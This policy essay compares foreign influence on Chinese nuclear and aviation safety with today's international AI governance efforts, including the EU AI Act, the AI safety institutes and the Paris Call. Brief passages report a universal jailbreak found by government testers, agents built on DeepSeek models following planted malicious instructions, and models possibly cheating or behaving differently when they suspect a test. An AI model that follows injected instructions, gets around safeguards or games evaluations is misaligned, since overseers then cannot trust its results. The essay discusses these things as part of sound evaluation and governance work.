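Ding and Li (2026) attribute much of China's safety gains to industry associations. They call some of these associations "reputation collectives", meaning groups whose members the public judges together. After Chernobyl, people in many countries turned against nuclear companies in general, including those that had never run a Soviet reactor. So a well-run company in such an industry has a selfish reason to help a badly run one abroad.

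They contrast this with a certification club, which gives members a badge that sets them apart from other firms, as an organic label does for a farm. A club protects the value of its badge by keeping weak firms out, but a reputation collective gains nothing by excluding them, because an accident at an excluded firm would hurt everyone just as much.

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. In a WANO peer review, experienced staff from other companies spend two or three weeks at a plant, comparing the work they observe with WANO's standards. The operator receives a confidential report. *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices* (Zhou, Luo and Lee, 2026) describes these best practices as portable routines, but finds them hard to harmonise even between Japan, China and South Korea.

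Ding and Li found that WANO carried out 29 peer review activities in China between 2016 and 2018, while the IAEA sent three missions. Chinese companies were also prominent in WANO early on. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the association elected Qian Zhimin, the chairman of a large Chinese nuclear company, as its president when China had only 11 operating reactors. The post is honorary, so his election is better evidence of China's standing in the association than of safety at its plants.

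The gap between 29 and three is large, but both numbers count only foreign visitors. They leave out China's own regulator, which had hundreds of staff, including inspectors in regional offices, and could order a plant to make changes, while WANO could only advise. They also leave out China's exchanges with foreign regulators, such as the NRC. The count shows that WANO was in frequent contact with Chinese plants, but not what the plants changed afterwards, and researchers can't find out because the reports are confidential.

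In aviation, Ding and Li look at the safety audits of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. Auditors use a common set of standards to check how an airline manages areas such as pilot training, maintenance and cargo. An airline has to pass to be an IATA member, and IATA publishes a register of those that pass. The public register makes the scheme resemble a certification club, but passengers also judge airlines together after a crash, so the two mechanisms are harder to tell apart here than at WANO.

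IATA also did not start its audits until 2003, so they cannot explain any of the fall in incidents between 1994 and 2002. After that, they overlapped with government action. The Marron Institute treats them as part of the regulator's reform of the industry. If that is right, the regulator deserves some of the credit for whatever they achieved. At a safety forum in Beijing, the head of IATA (2015) credited China's "exemplary safety record" to the combined efforts of the government, airlines and airports, among others.

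Ding and Li did not interview Chinese practitioners, so they have no first-hand accounts of why a plant manager or an airline changed a procedure. Their study is designed to distinguish between private mechanisms. It gives good reason to think that WANO helps weak members instead of shutting them out, but it does not estimate how much of the safety gains came from industry and how much from regulators, so the regulators' contribution needs separate evidence.

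### American checks at a Chinese reactor

The best-documented case of a foreign regulator changing Chinese practice concerns the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. The NRC and Chinese authorities had cooperated since 1981, but their work expanded when China decided to buy four AP1000s. On 16 December 2006, China signed an understanding with the US Energy Department about the purchase. The next day, China's nuclear regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), asked the NRC for help.

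According to *Proposed Plan for Cooperation with China on the AP1000* (Lee, 2007), the Chinese asked the NRC to comment on China's safety evaluation of the AP1000 reactor design, train Chinese staff and join Chinese inspections of factories making important parts. They also proposed sending staff to work at the NRC for three to six months, and offered to pay the travel and living costs of Americans who came to teach in China. These requests made sense because NNSA then lacked the research capacity to verify the designs of the reactors China was buying.

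The NRC also expected to learn from the work. China would build the first AP1000s, so American inspectors could watch the construction of a design they had approved only on paper. Lee expected the NRC to benefit most from the factory inspections. The plan set aside about 4.5 full-time posts from existing budgets, fewer than the NRC was using to help former Soviet countries in 1999. American officials were still reviewing whether China could have the NRC's safety codes, and NRC staff were discussing other concerns with the intelligence agencies. The two regulators signed a memorandum in May 2007, and slides by Tappert (2012), an NRC official, list an agreement on the codes.

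In March 2010, NRC staff visited Sanmen, on China's east coast, where the first two AP1000s were under construction. Johnson (2010), in *Foreign Trip Report on United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Visit*, reports that NNSA was requiring the plant to follow two parts of the American licensing system. One was a list of questions the NRC had left open when it approved the design, which each plant's owner has to answer. The other was a set of inspections and tests, with pass marks fixed in advance, to prove that the finished plant matches what the regulator approved.

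The requirement affected the people building the plant. Sanmen's owner asked to discuss with the NRC how to prioritize the tests. Two NRC inspectors arrived that April to explain the American approach, one for three weeks and the other for three months. At the time, five NNSA staff were working at the NRC. Westinghouse planned to send 120 people from China's AP1000 plants to learn at American ones, in two groups of 60 for two months each.

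This evidence is stronger than a count of meetings because it shows that a Chinese site had to meet a specific American requirement. But China had bought an American design with American paperwork, so American tests were the obvious ones to use. The report does not indicate whether NNSA applied them to its French, Russian or Chinese designs. There is also no public comparison of building faults at Sanmen and other Chinese sites. In September 2018, Sanmen 1 became the first AP1000 in the world to enter commercial operation, according to Reuters Events' *US AP1000 project owners set new risk terms*. The first one in the United States followed about five years later.

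### IAEA reviews and the shock of Fukushima

The IAEA sent foreign regulators to review NNSA in 2010, and they returned in 2016 to check on progress. The Fukushima accident happened between the two visits, so it is hard to tell how much the first visit achieved.

Within a week of the accident, China had stopped approving new reactors and ordered inspections of its operating reactors and the 26 under construction. Inspectors found that some plants had no guidelines for handling a severe accident. The government listed 16 areas to fix by 2015, mostly related to backup systems, floods and earthquakes. A plan approved in 2012 recommended spending about $13 billion on safety by 2015 and called for Chinese rules to match international standards fully by 2020.

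The regulator also grew quickly. Nakano gives these figures for its staff:

| Part of the regulator | Before the expansion | After |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 59 | 85 |
| Technical centre | 170 | 600 |
| Regional offices | 110 | 331 |
| Total | 339 | 1,016 |

This growth had other likely causes besides an IAEA review team's visit less than a year earlier. In 2010, some researchers advising China's cabinet were already warning that NNSA lacked independence and that too many agencies shared responsibility for nuclear safety. Fukushima then gave the government an urgent reason to act, as it did in Japan.

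In *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Post-Fukushima*, Lam, Cheung and colleagues used newspaper coverage to track official attention to nuclear safety and found that it surged after the accident. The extra staff and the halt in approvals suggest that the concern was real, although newspaper coverage can't show whether plants became safer. The halt also led to lower plans for nuclear capacity. Before Fukushima, officials had indicated that China might have as much as 86 gigawatts by 2020, but afterwards they set a target of 58.

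Reform left some weaknesses in place. In 2013 NNSA was still part of the environment ministry and did not control its own budget or appointments. Nakano estimated that NNSA would need roughly twice as many staff to oversee 58 gigawatts of nuclear capacity as thoroughly as regulators elsewhere.

A third IAEA team visited in July 2025. It called NNSA strong, competent and trusted, praised its use of AI tools, and said China would need to recruit and train many more people for nuclear regulation (IAEA, 2025). The number of reactors had grown from 32 to 59 since the 2016 visit, and another 32 were under construction. The team also asked NNSA to set up a full programme for overseeing safety culture and to write down how it plans inspections. Those are basic tasks for a regulator that had already been reviewed twice, though such fast expansion will keep creating new work for its inspectors.

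### A regulator that slowed its own industry

American officials were helping China to regulate aviation well before the largest reforms. Aviation Week's *China tackles critical aviation safety issues* (1995) describes the two governments' joint work on a regulatory system, including exchange programmes. This work coincided with the early part of the fall in incidents. The Americans could teach Chinese officials how to write rules and inspect airlines, but only the Chinese government could enforce the rules by grounding an airline that ignored them.

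Two crashes in the spring of 2002 pushed it to use that power. An Air China Boeing 767 crashed in South Korea, and a few weeks later a China Northern jet crashed off Dalian, killing 112 people. Officials blamed the second crash on a passenger who had started a fire after taking out several life insurance policies, but the crash still led to calls for change at the regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC). The leadership promoted the CAAC's deputy director, Yang Yuanyuan, and told him to show that China could meet world safety standards or face another shake-up, according to a 2007 Wall Street Journal article reposted by Wenxuecity.

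Yang made use of his good relations with American industry. The political scientist John Yasuda, in *Explaining Policy Failure in China*, describes how the CAAC asked Boeing and foreign airlines to help train pilots, gave international bodies more access to crash sites and introduced checklists for pilots and ground staff. It tested these measures first, and Yang often decided himself which to keep. He also closed routes and airports, delayed deliveries of new aircraft and warned airlines that they could lose their licences. Flight Safety Foundation's *President's Message* (2007) praised China for holding safety constant and letting growth vary when other countries did the reverse. The foundation had given Yang a lifetime achievement award the year before, so it was not neutral, but Yasuda's interviews support this account.

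In Yasuda's view, Chinese regulators used international standards and foreign expertise to push through reforms that they controlled. Foreign advice could also help them resist airlines and local governments that wanted faster growth, because a rule that the rest of the world already follows is harder to dismiss. In a later interview, *China's Policy Failures*, Yasuda acknowledged the help from Boeing, Airbus and a group of airlines, but gave more weight to the CAAC's own pilot projects.

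Yasuda interviewed former regulators, airline executives and pilots, whose knowledge is missing from Ding and Li's study. But former regulators have reason to stress what regulators did. Yasuda also did not try to measure how much each reform reduced crashes, because his main aim was to explain why a system that had improved safety could not reduce delays.

Sources disagree about when the turnaround began. Yasuda dates the regulator's new focus on safety to the late 1990s and says China was a world leader by the early 2000s, while the Marron Institute puts the change after 2002. An early turnaround would make the exchanges with American officials in the 1990s a more likely cause, while a late one would make Yang's reforms, and perhaps IATA's audits, more likely. The incident rates for 1994 and 2008 cannot settle the question, because they don't show when in those 14 years the rate fell fastest.

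China's tight control of aviation had drawbacks. Its flights were delayed by 43 minutes on average, compared with 27 worldwide. One executive told Yasuda that Chinese controllers left about three minutes between aircraft where 90 seconds would be normal. More worryingly for safety, Boeing's chief adviser in China said that pilots would not mention a problem because they expected to be fired. After the 2022 crash, the CAAC urged frontline staff to "dare" to report hazards (Thomas, 2022, *China seeks airline whistleblowers to highlight safety breaches*). Punishment may work well when many airlines are breaking basic rules, but once most comply, a regulator depends more on people admitting to small mistakes.

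### Could newer equipment explain it?

In the 1990s, Chinese airlines were replacing Soviet-built aircraft with Boeings and Airbuses. Two of the Soviet-built planes, both Tu-154s, crashed in 1994 and 1999, killing a total of 221 people. Retiring such aircraft would have made flying safer even if the CAAC had done nothing else.

Newer aircraft alone probably do not explain China's gains in aviation safety. The Air China jet that crashed in 2002 was a Boeing 767. Investigators found that its first officer, who had made only two previous flights as a 767 co-pilot, was too focused on the weather and failed to warn the pilot in time, a training problem that a newer aircraft does not solve. China's accident rate also fell well below the world average, and new aircraft alone should not have put China ahead of other countries that bought them. A comparison with airlines flying similar fleets would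 be fairer, though, because some countries in that average fly older aircraft.

Newer reactors also have better safety systems than older ones. But China imported designs from France, Canada, Russia and the United States, and a commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2011) warned that running so many types at once was extremely dangerous. Inspectors and operators have to learn each design separately, and a lesson from one may not apply to another. China's government recognised the problem in its 2012 safety plan. This variety makes it harder to attribute China's good safety record to equipment alone, although severe accidents are so rare that the record is weak evidence of safety.

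### Where the evidence runs out

The explanations can be compared by how far the evidence for each one extends through four steps: contact, a changed rule, changed practice and fewer accidents.

| Explanation | Furthest documented step | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| WANO's peer reviews | Contact: 29 review activities in three years | That plants improved because of them |
| IATA's audits | Contact: airlines audited against common standards | That they changed what Chinese airlines did, apart from the regulator's reforms |
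| The NRC's help with the AP1000 | A changed rule, and the start of changed practice at Sanmen | Better construction, and any effect on other reactors |
| IAEA reviews | Contact: advice in 2010, 2016 and 2025 | That the advice, more than Fukushima, led to reform |
| American help with aviation | Changed practice: new pilot training with Boeing and foreign airlines | How much of the fall in accidents it caused |
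| The CAAC's reforms | Changed practice: closed routes, delayed aircraft, threatened licences | How much of the fall in accidents they caused |
| Nuclear reform after Fukushima | Changed practice: inspections, a halt in approvals, three times the staff | Any reduction in the risk of an accident |
| Newer equipment | Changed practice: different aircraft and reactors in use | How much of the improvement it explains |

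There is good evidence of fewer accidents only in aviation, and nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed. The case that domestic reform explains the gains is also strongest in aviation, because the CAAC could limit growth and is known to have done so. In nuclear power, the Chinese government's response to Fukushima is better documented than the effects of any foreign visit. Foreigners mostly supplied the content of reforms, such as training methods and the tests at Sanmen, after Chinese officials had asked for it.

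There may be no exact way to divide the credit between industry associations and regulators. Suppose foreign training halves the number of accidents, but only if a regulator makes airlines apply it, and the regulator has nothing useful to enforce without the training. Removing either one would eliminate the whole gain, so all of it could be attributed to either. Ding and Li's evidence for industry associations and Yasuda's for regulators could then both be right.

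WANO could use its own records to answer the narrower question of whether its visits improved performance at Chinese plants. It knows when its teams visited each plant, what they advised and how the plant performed before and afterwards. If plants improved soon after their visits, while similar plants still waiting for one did not, that would be much better evidence of the visits' effect than the number of visits. WANO could publish the comparison without naming any plant.

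## Which public bodies are trying to shape AI safety practice abroad?

Few of the public bodies now working on AI safety have powers like those of China's aviation regulator, which in 2002 could close routes and threaten to withdraw licences to make airlines safer. The European Union's AI Office can fine companies that develop large AI models, and Chinese authorities can keep a model off the Chinese market. Most other governments working on AI safety rely on an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks but usually cannot enforce rules.

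Governments announced a lot of cooperation on AI in 2026, but outsiders can check very little of it. The table shows how far each effort has progressed from contact to a changed rule, then changed practice, and then fewer accidents.

| Effort | Who has to comply | Furthest step documented by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering AI models in the EU, wherever they are based | A changed rule; some changed practice, though other causes are possible |
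| Testing by the British and American institutes | Nobody; companies volunteer | Changed practice at two companies |
| International network of institutes | Nobody | Contact, including joint tests and voluntary guidance |
| UK-Canada partnership | Nobody | Contact |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Member states, once it is running | Contact: 29 countries have signed |
| US-China dialogue | Nobody | Contact, with an incident channel agreed |
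| Paris Call | Nobody | Contact, with promises from governments and companies |

Nobody has shown that any of these efforts reduced accidents, and governments have not yet agreed what counts as one.

### How Europe's law applies to foreign developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts an AI model on the European market, even if it has no office there. Like the American rules for foreign medicine factories, it sets conditions for market access that apply to companies, not their governments. A foreign developer of a general-purpose model, such as one used in a chatbot, must normally appoint a representative in the EU to keep its paperwork and answer the AI Office's questions.

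The duties for these models began in August 2025. Developers must document how they built and tested a model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The law adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations falls into this group. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce any serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

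Under the Act's timetable, the AI Office could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

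The law will probably affect practice outside Europe, because training a large model costs so much that a company is unlikely to make a separate one for Europeans. The model it tests for the AI Office would then be the same one it sells everywhere else.

However, there is little evidence that this has happened. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Act came into force. Since January 2026, Californian law has also required the largest developers to publish such frameworks and report serious incidents, so an American company that does both may be doing so to comply with that law. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excluded users based in the EU from the versions that can read images.

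No study seems to have separated the Act's effect from these other causes. A study could try to do this by comparing how thoroughly the code's signatories and Meta tested their models before and after July 2025. The Californian law applies to all of them, but Meta did not sign the code.

The Act also has a gap, because its duties for models apply mainly when a company offers the model in the EU. A developer that keeps its most capable model for its own staff in California may therefore have few obligations to the AI Office.

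Europe may influence foreign lawmakers as well as foreign companies. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, is like the EU's in that it sets duties for high-impact uses and very large models, and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years, so the resemblance doesn't show that they copied the EU.

### An American centre told to resist foreign rules

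The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it new tasks. CAISI is the government's main contact for AI companies. It makes voluntary agreements with them to test their models, mostly for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also assesses foreign models, and the department told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

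CAISI therefore has a duty to oppose some of the rules that Europe's AI Office may want to enforce, although both belong to the same international network. The US nuclear regulator also opposed binding treaties, but it was helping weak regulators at the same time. CAISI's published tasks include no similar help.

American companies deal with CAISI by choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that "everything has been voluntary by the companies", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the president has since signed an order creating a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models.

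CAISI can test a foreign model without permission if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make the model work. In September 2025 it reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. A developer could use such a finding to fix its model, but DeepSeek had reason to be suspicious because the Commerce Department presented the results as proof that American AI was better. There is no public sign that DeepSeek changed anything in response.

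Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the most direct evidence of a public body changing practice abroad. It has no power over American companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI have let it look for weaknesses in their safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards after British and American testers found a universal jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes.

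The companies chose what to test and what to publish, so these accounts probably leave out disputes. But they describe a specific fault and the repair that followed, which most of the evidence on nuclear peer review does not. The British institute has no power to make a company keep cooperating.

### The network of institutes

Ten governments and institutions founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Before the first meeting, *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, urged the members to agree on objectives, deliverables and timelines.

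At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as its coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably played a part too. Britain and the United States had already taken "safety" out of the names of their own institutes, and the American centre, which has orders to resist foreign regulation, can more easily belong to a group that works on measurement.

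Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began by testing a model together. American, British and Singaporean testers examined the general knowledge of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, along with its command of several languages and whether it made things up when summarising a text. The network says the exercise was meant to explore methods, not to produce new findings about safety.

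A second exercise, published in June 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest when testers deliberately tried to get past them. Members used another AI model to grade the answers and had people check the grades. The people did not always agree with the model, and the members concluded that automated grading still needed human oversight. A third exercise that summer tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, for fraud, leaks of private data and cyberattacks.

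Nuclear regulators that review reactors together must later decide whether to license them. The institutes make no licensing decisions, so they can learn from a disagreement about a model without having to resolve it.

### What the July 2026 guidance covers

The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the customer. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that a computer can grade, most of which measure what a model can do.

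Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then choose an existing test and check that it suits the purpose. A test is of little use if all the best models already score near the top, or if a model has seen the questions in training.

The next step is capability elicitation, which means adjusting the instructions and settings until the model shows what it can do. A model that fails because of a badly worded question may look safer than it is. But evaluators can also overestimate a model if they adjust the instructions on the same questions they use for the final score. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, however the evaluators word the instructions. If they try 20 wordings and report the best result, they can expect a score of about 59 by luck alone.

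The guidance deals with this by splitting the questions into separate groups. Evaluators look at perhaps two to five questions to see how the model behaves. They use roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustments and keep the other 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the final score. They should also record every setting they tried, including whether the developer's safeguards were on.

Evaluators should keep full logs during the test and read some of them. The model may have cheated, for instance by finding the answers online, or behaved differently because something in the question suggested it was being tested. The company hosting the model may also be running a degraded version. Evaluators should repeat each question several times, report how uncertain the result is, and compare a sample of the automated grades with human ones.

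All this would make results from different countries easier to compare, but the document sets no pass marks and doesn't explain how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows every step still won't know what score should worry a government. The owners of the Sanmen reactor in China, by contrast, had to meet American tests with pass marks set in advance.

The document also leaves out tests of agents, of safeguards, of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and of how much it helps a person do harm. These tests are closer to what governments fear most. The network chose automated tests partly because new evaluators are likely to start with them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

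Some members have published their own advice on questions the document leaves open. The Canadian institute argues for openness about methods, but would withhold material such as test questions on biological weapons or ways to get around a model's safeguards. The French institute advises evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform, and what result would change that decision.

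No member has to follow the network's guidance or report whether it does. Western Europe's nuclear regulators went much further when they graded themselves against common reference levels and challenged one another's grades. The guidance is still linked to binding rules, because the EU's code of practice requires developers' evaluations to be sound, to hold up outside the test and to be repeatable, and the guidance explains how to do much of this. If the AI Office treated the guidance as a sign of good testing, the guidance would gain some legal weight in Europe, as the IAEA's transport rules did through other agreements.

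### Britain and Canada renew a partnership

Two institutes can work together more closely than a group of ten. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership they began in May 2024.

The British and Canadian governments plan regular exchanges between their institutes about what the newest models can do, what risks are emerging and how to test for them. They will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This should let them exchange details too sensitive for the wider network.

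Other parts of the partnership are less definite. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the institutes are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The governments will also work on technical standards compatible enough for each country to recognise the other's security practices. That might eventually allow reliance, where one institute uses the other's tests in place of its own, but the announcement includes no date and no specific model for the institutes to test together.

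Both countries are also seeking wider agreements. Canada's prime minister signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the United Nations in September 2026. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and has promised to put AI at the centre of its presidency. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### China's regulator and China's forum

China regulates AI at home mainly through the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees the internet. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow its rules on content, data and security. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. The rules cover foreign services too, but they give China little influence over the leading American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic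 do not offer their models in mainland China, so China cannot pressure them by threatening to block their access to its market.

Chinese rules may have more influence abroad through Chinese models. A company in Brazil or Kenya that downloads one gets whatever safety work the developer did to satisfy Chinese regulators. But much of that work concerns political content, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

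China has no single counterpart to the British institute. In February 2025 several research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in discussions with foreign institutes. It has no power to enforce rules, and its members are existing organisations with other responsibilities.

The Chinese government has put more diplomatic effort into a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, and its headquarters will be in the city. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable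 direction". China's foreign ministry says the proposal reflects the hopes of developing countries and is meant to narrow the gap in access to AI.

These aims are as broad as the opening clauses of most treaties. China Daily's account mentions no inspectors, testing programme or binding standards, and signing an agreement does not by itself create a working organisation. The new body may matter more because of which countries it includes. The network of institutes has only one African member, Kenya, and no Latin American members. Many governments may want training and affordable AI more than advice on how to split test questions. If the Shanghai organisation provides these, they may also adopt its safety practices, just as many countries that built a securities regulator from nothing adopted practices from the United States.

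### Washington and Beijing agree to a channel

The United States and China held direct talks about AI risks in May 2024, then none for two years. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi stated that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume the talks, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent said the aim was to agree on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

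Bessent told reporters in New York on 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Chinese state media confirmed only that the two sides had discussed AI. According to 财新网's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026), American export controls on advanced chips were not on the agenda for these AI talks. Leaving them out removed the subject most likely to end the talks, but it also meant that the United States was not using access to those chips, which China wants from it most, to obtain anything on safety.

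During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two presidents approved a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". This may be why the US nuclear regulator's web page on AI uses that term.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. The channel's usefulness will depend on that definition. A government might readily report that criminals had stolen a model, because the other side could help find them. It would be less willing to report that its leading company had lost control of an agent for a day, although its rival could learn more from that.

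Both governments have also limited their expectations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past talks turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues, and that trust remains low on both sides.

The channel was apparently still unfinished nearly seven weeks after the summit. On 11 November, Bessent said the United States would use the APEC summit in Shenzhen to hold talks with China on superintelligence. He hoped the two countries would build a channel for reporting risks and compare their standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Comparing tests would bring them closer to the technical exchanges that nuclear regulators have had for decades. But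 finance and trade officials have led the talks so far, and a working exchange would need the people who run the tests.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting declaration, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

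The text stayed open to new signatures. The version Government.nl published the next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer lists the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas where the signatories want quick results. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

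The signatories made three main commitments. The first is to build a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, drawing on the network of institutes, and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The second is to accept responsibility according to their role, which for developers includes disclosing known risks. The third is to share information about serious incidents.

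Many of these commitments could be met by doing little. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company can argue that it already does enough. The signatories will explore whether a new mechanism for incidents would help. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this adds nothing where authorities have set or recognised none. The declaration includes no shared limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth.

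In their most specific promise, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, including during training and when only their own staff use it. On paper, this covers the period before release, where the EU's law is weakest. It can't help once a company has published a model's weights, because copies then run on other people's machines. Outsiders also can't yet check whether a company's shutdown mechanism works.

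The promise to publish test findings will be easier to check. If the shared collection of results appears and includes unfavourable findings about the signatories' own models, the Paris Call will have changed what companies and governments disclose.

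## Which of these methods could work for AI?

A company that signed the Paris Call and then kept quiet about a serious incident would face no penalty. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and medicines sometimes got other countries to do more than make promises, but each of their methods worked only under certain conditions. AI meets some of those conditions much better than others, and some critics think the comparison with nuclear technology is misleading.

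### Is AI too different from nuclear technology?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the objections to doing so, which together make a strong case against the analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. A reactor is large, stays in one place and runs on material that inspectors can detect, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and run the model out of sight. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the beginning, whereas private companies develop AI and usually understand it better than officials do. Nobody could doubt that nuclear weapons were dangerous after Hiroshima, but governments still disagree about the dangers of AI. AI also changes faster than international bodies can write rules.

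For a safety regulator, the biggest difference between nuclear power and AI may be that AI has no agreed safety measures. Western engineers who visited a Soviet-designed nuclear plant knew that it needed fire doors, better emergency cooling and clearer instructions for its operators. An expert who visits an AI company has no comparable list of what makes a model safe.

Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Scholars use ideas from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry over AI. Bold proposals from the 1940s make it easier to discuss bold ones now, and past failures serve as warnings. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a plan for AI that locked in one country's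 lead could fail for the same reason.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history. But critics mainly object to copying nuclear institutions, and most of the works Hatz found on an "IAEA for AI" also stress the limits of that model. The review covered only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it was likely to find the comparison useful. Anyone who wants to apply a particular nuclear method still has to show that it would work for AI.

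Some of the objections are also weaker against civil safety regulation than against arms control. Private companies build aircraft too, and the FAA could ground the 737 MAX even though Boeing understood the plane's software better than the FAA did. An AI regulator would likewise need its own experts as well as legal power.

### What could AI regulators teach one another?

Exchange and assistance worked best when one side had a method that the other could use straight away, as when China's regulator required American tests at Sanmen. AI safety institutes also have useful methods to share, such as ways of finding jailbreaks, but few could order a company to act on the results. AI companies have much of the most detailed knowledge and may not want foreign competitors to get it.

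Officials from different countries may also mean different things by a "safety test". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) finds that the United States and China both value testing, but Chinese tests focus more on politically sensitive content and less on abilities that could threaten national security. The paper identifies some common ground in using AI to help test new models, which the two sides could discuss without first agreeing on what every test should cover.

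Many of the scientists already know one another. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). This is a better start than the two countries' weapons laboratories had. But a scientist who writes papers with foreign colleagues may still be unable to discuss an employer's unreleased model.

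Officials in countries that buy AI rather than develop it need help choosing systems, testing them in local languages and responding when one fails in a hospital or a bank. Training would probably do the most good where a government already wants to regulate AI and will pay for staff, as Western aid did in Hungary and the Czech Republic. Donors would also have to keep repeating the training, because a test that identifies dangerous models this year may be useless next year, whereas an inspector can use knowledge of a reactor for decades.

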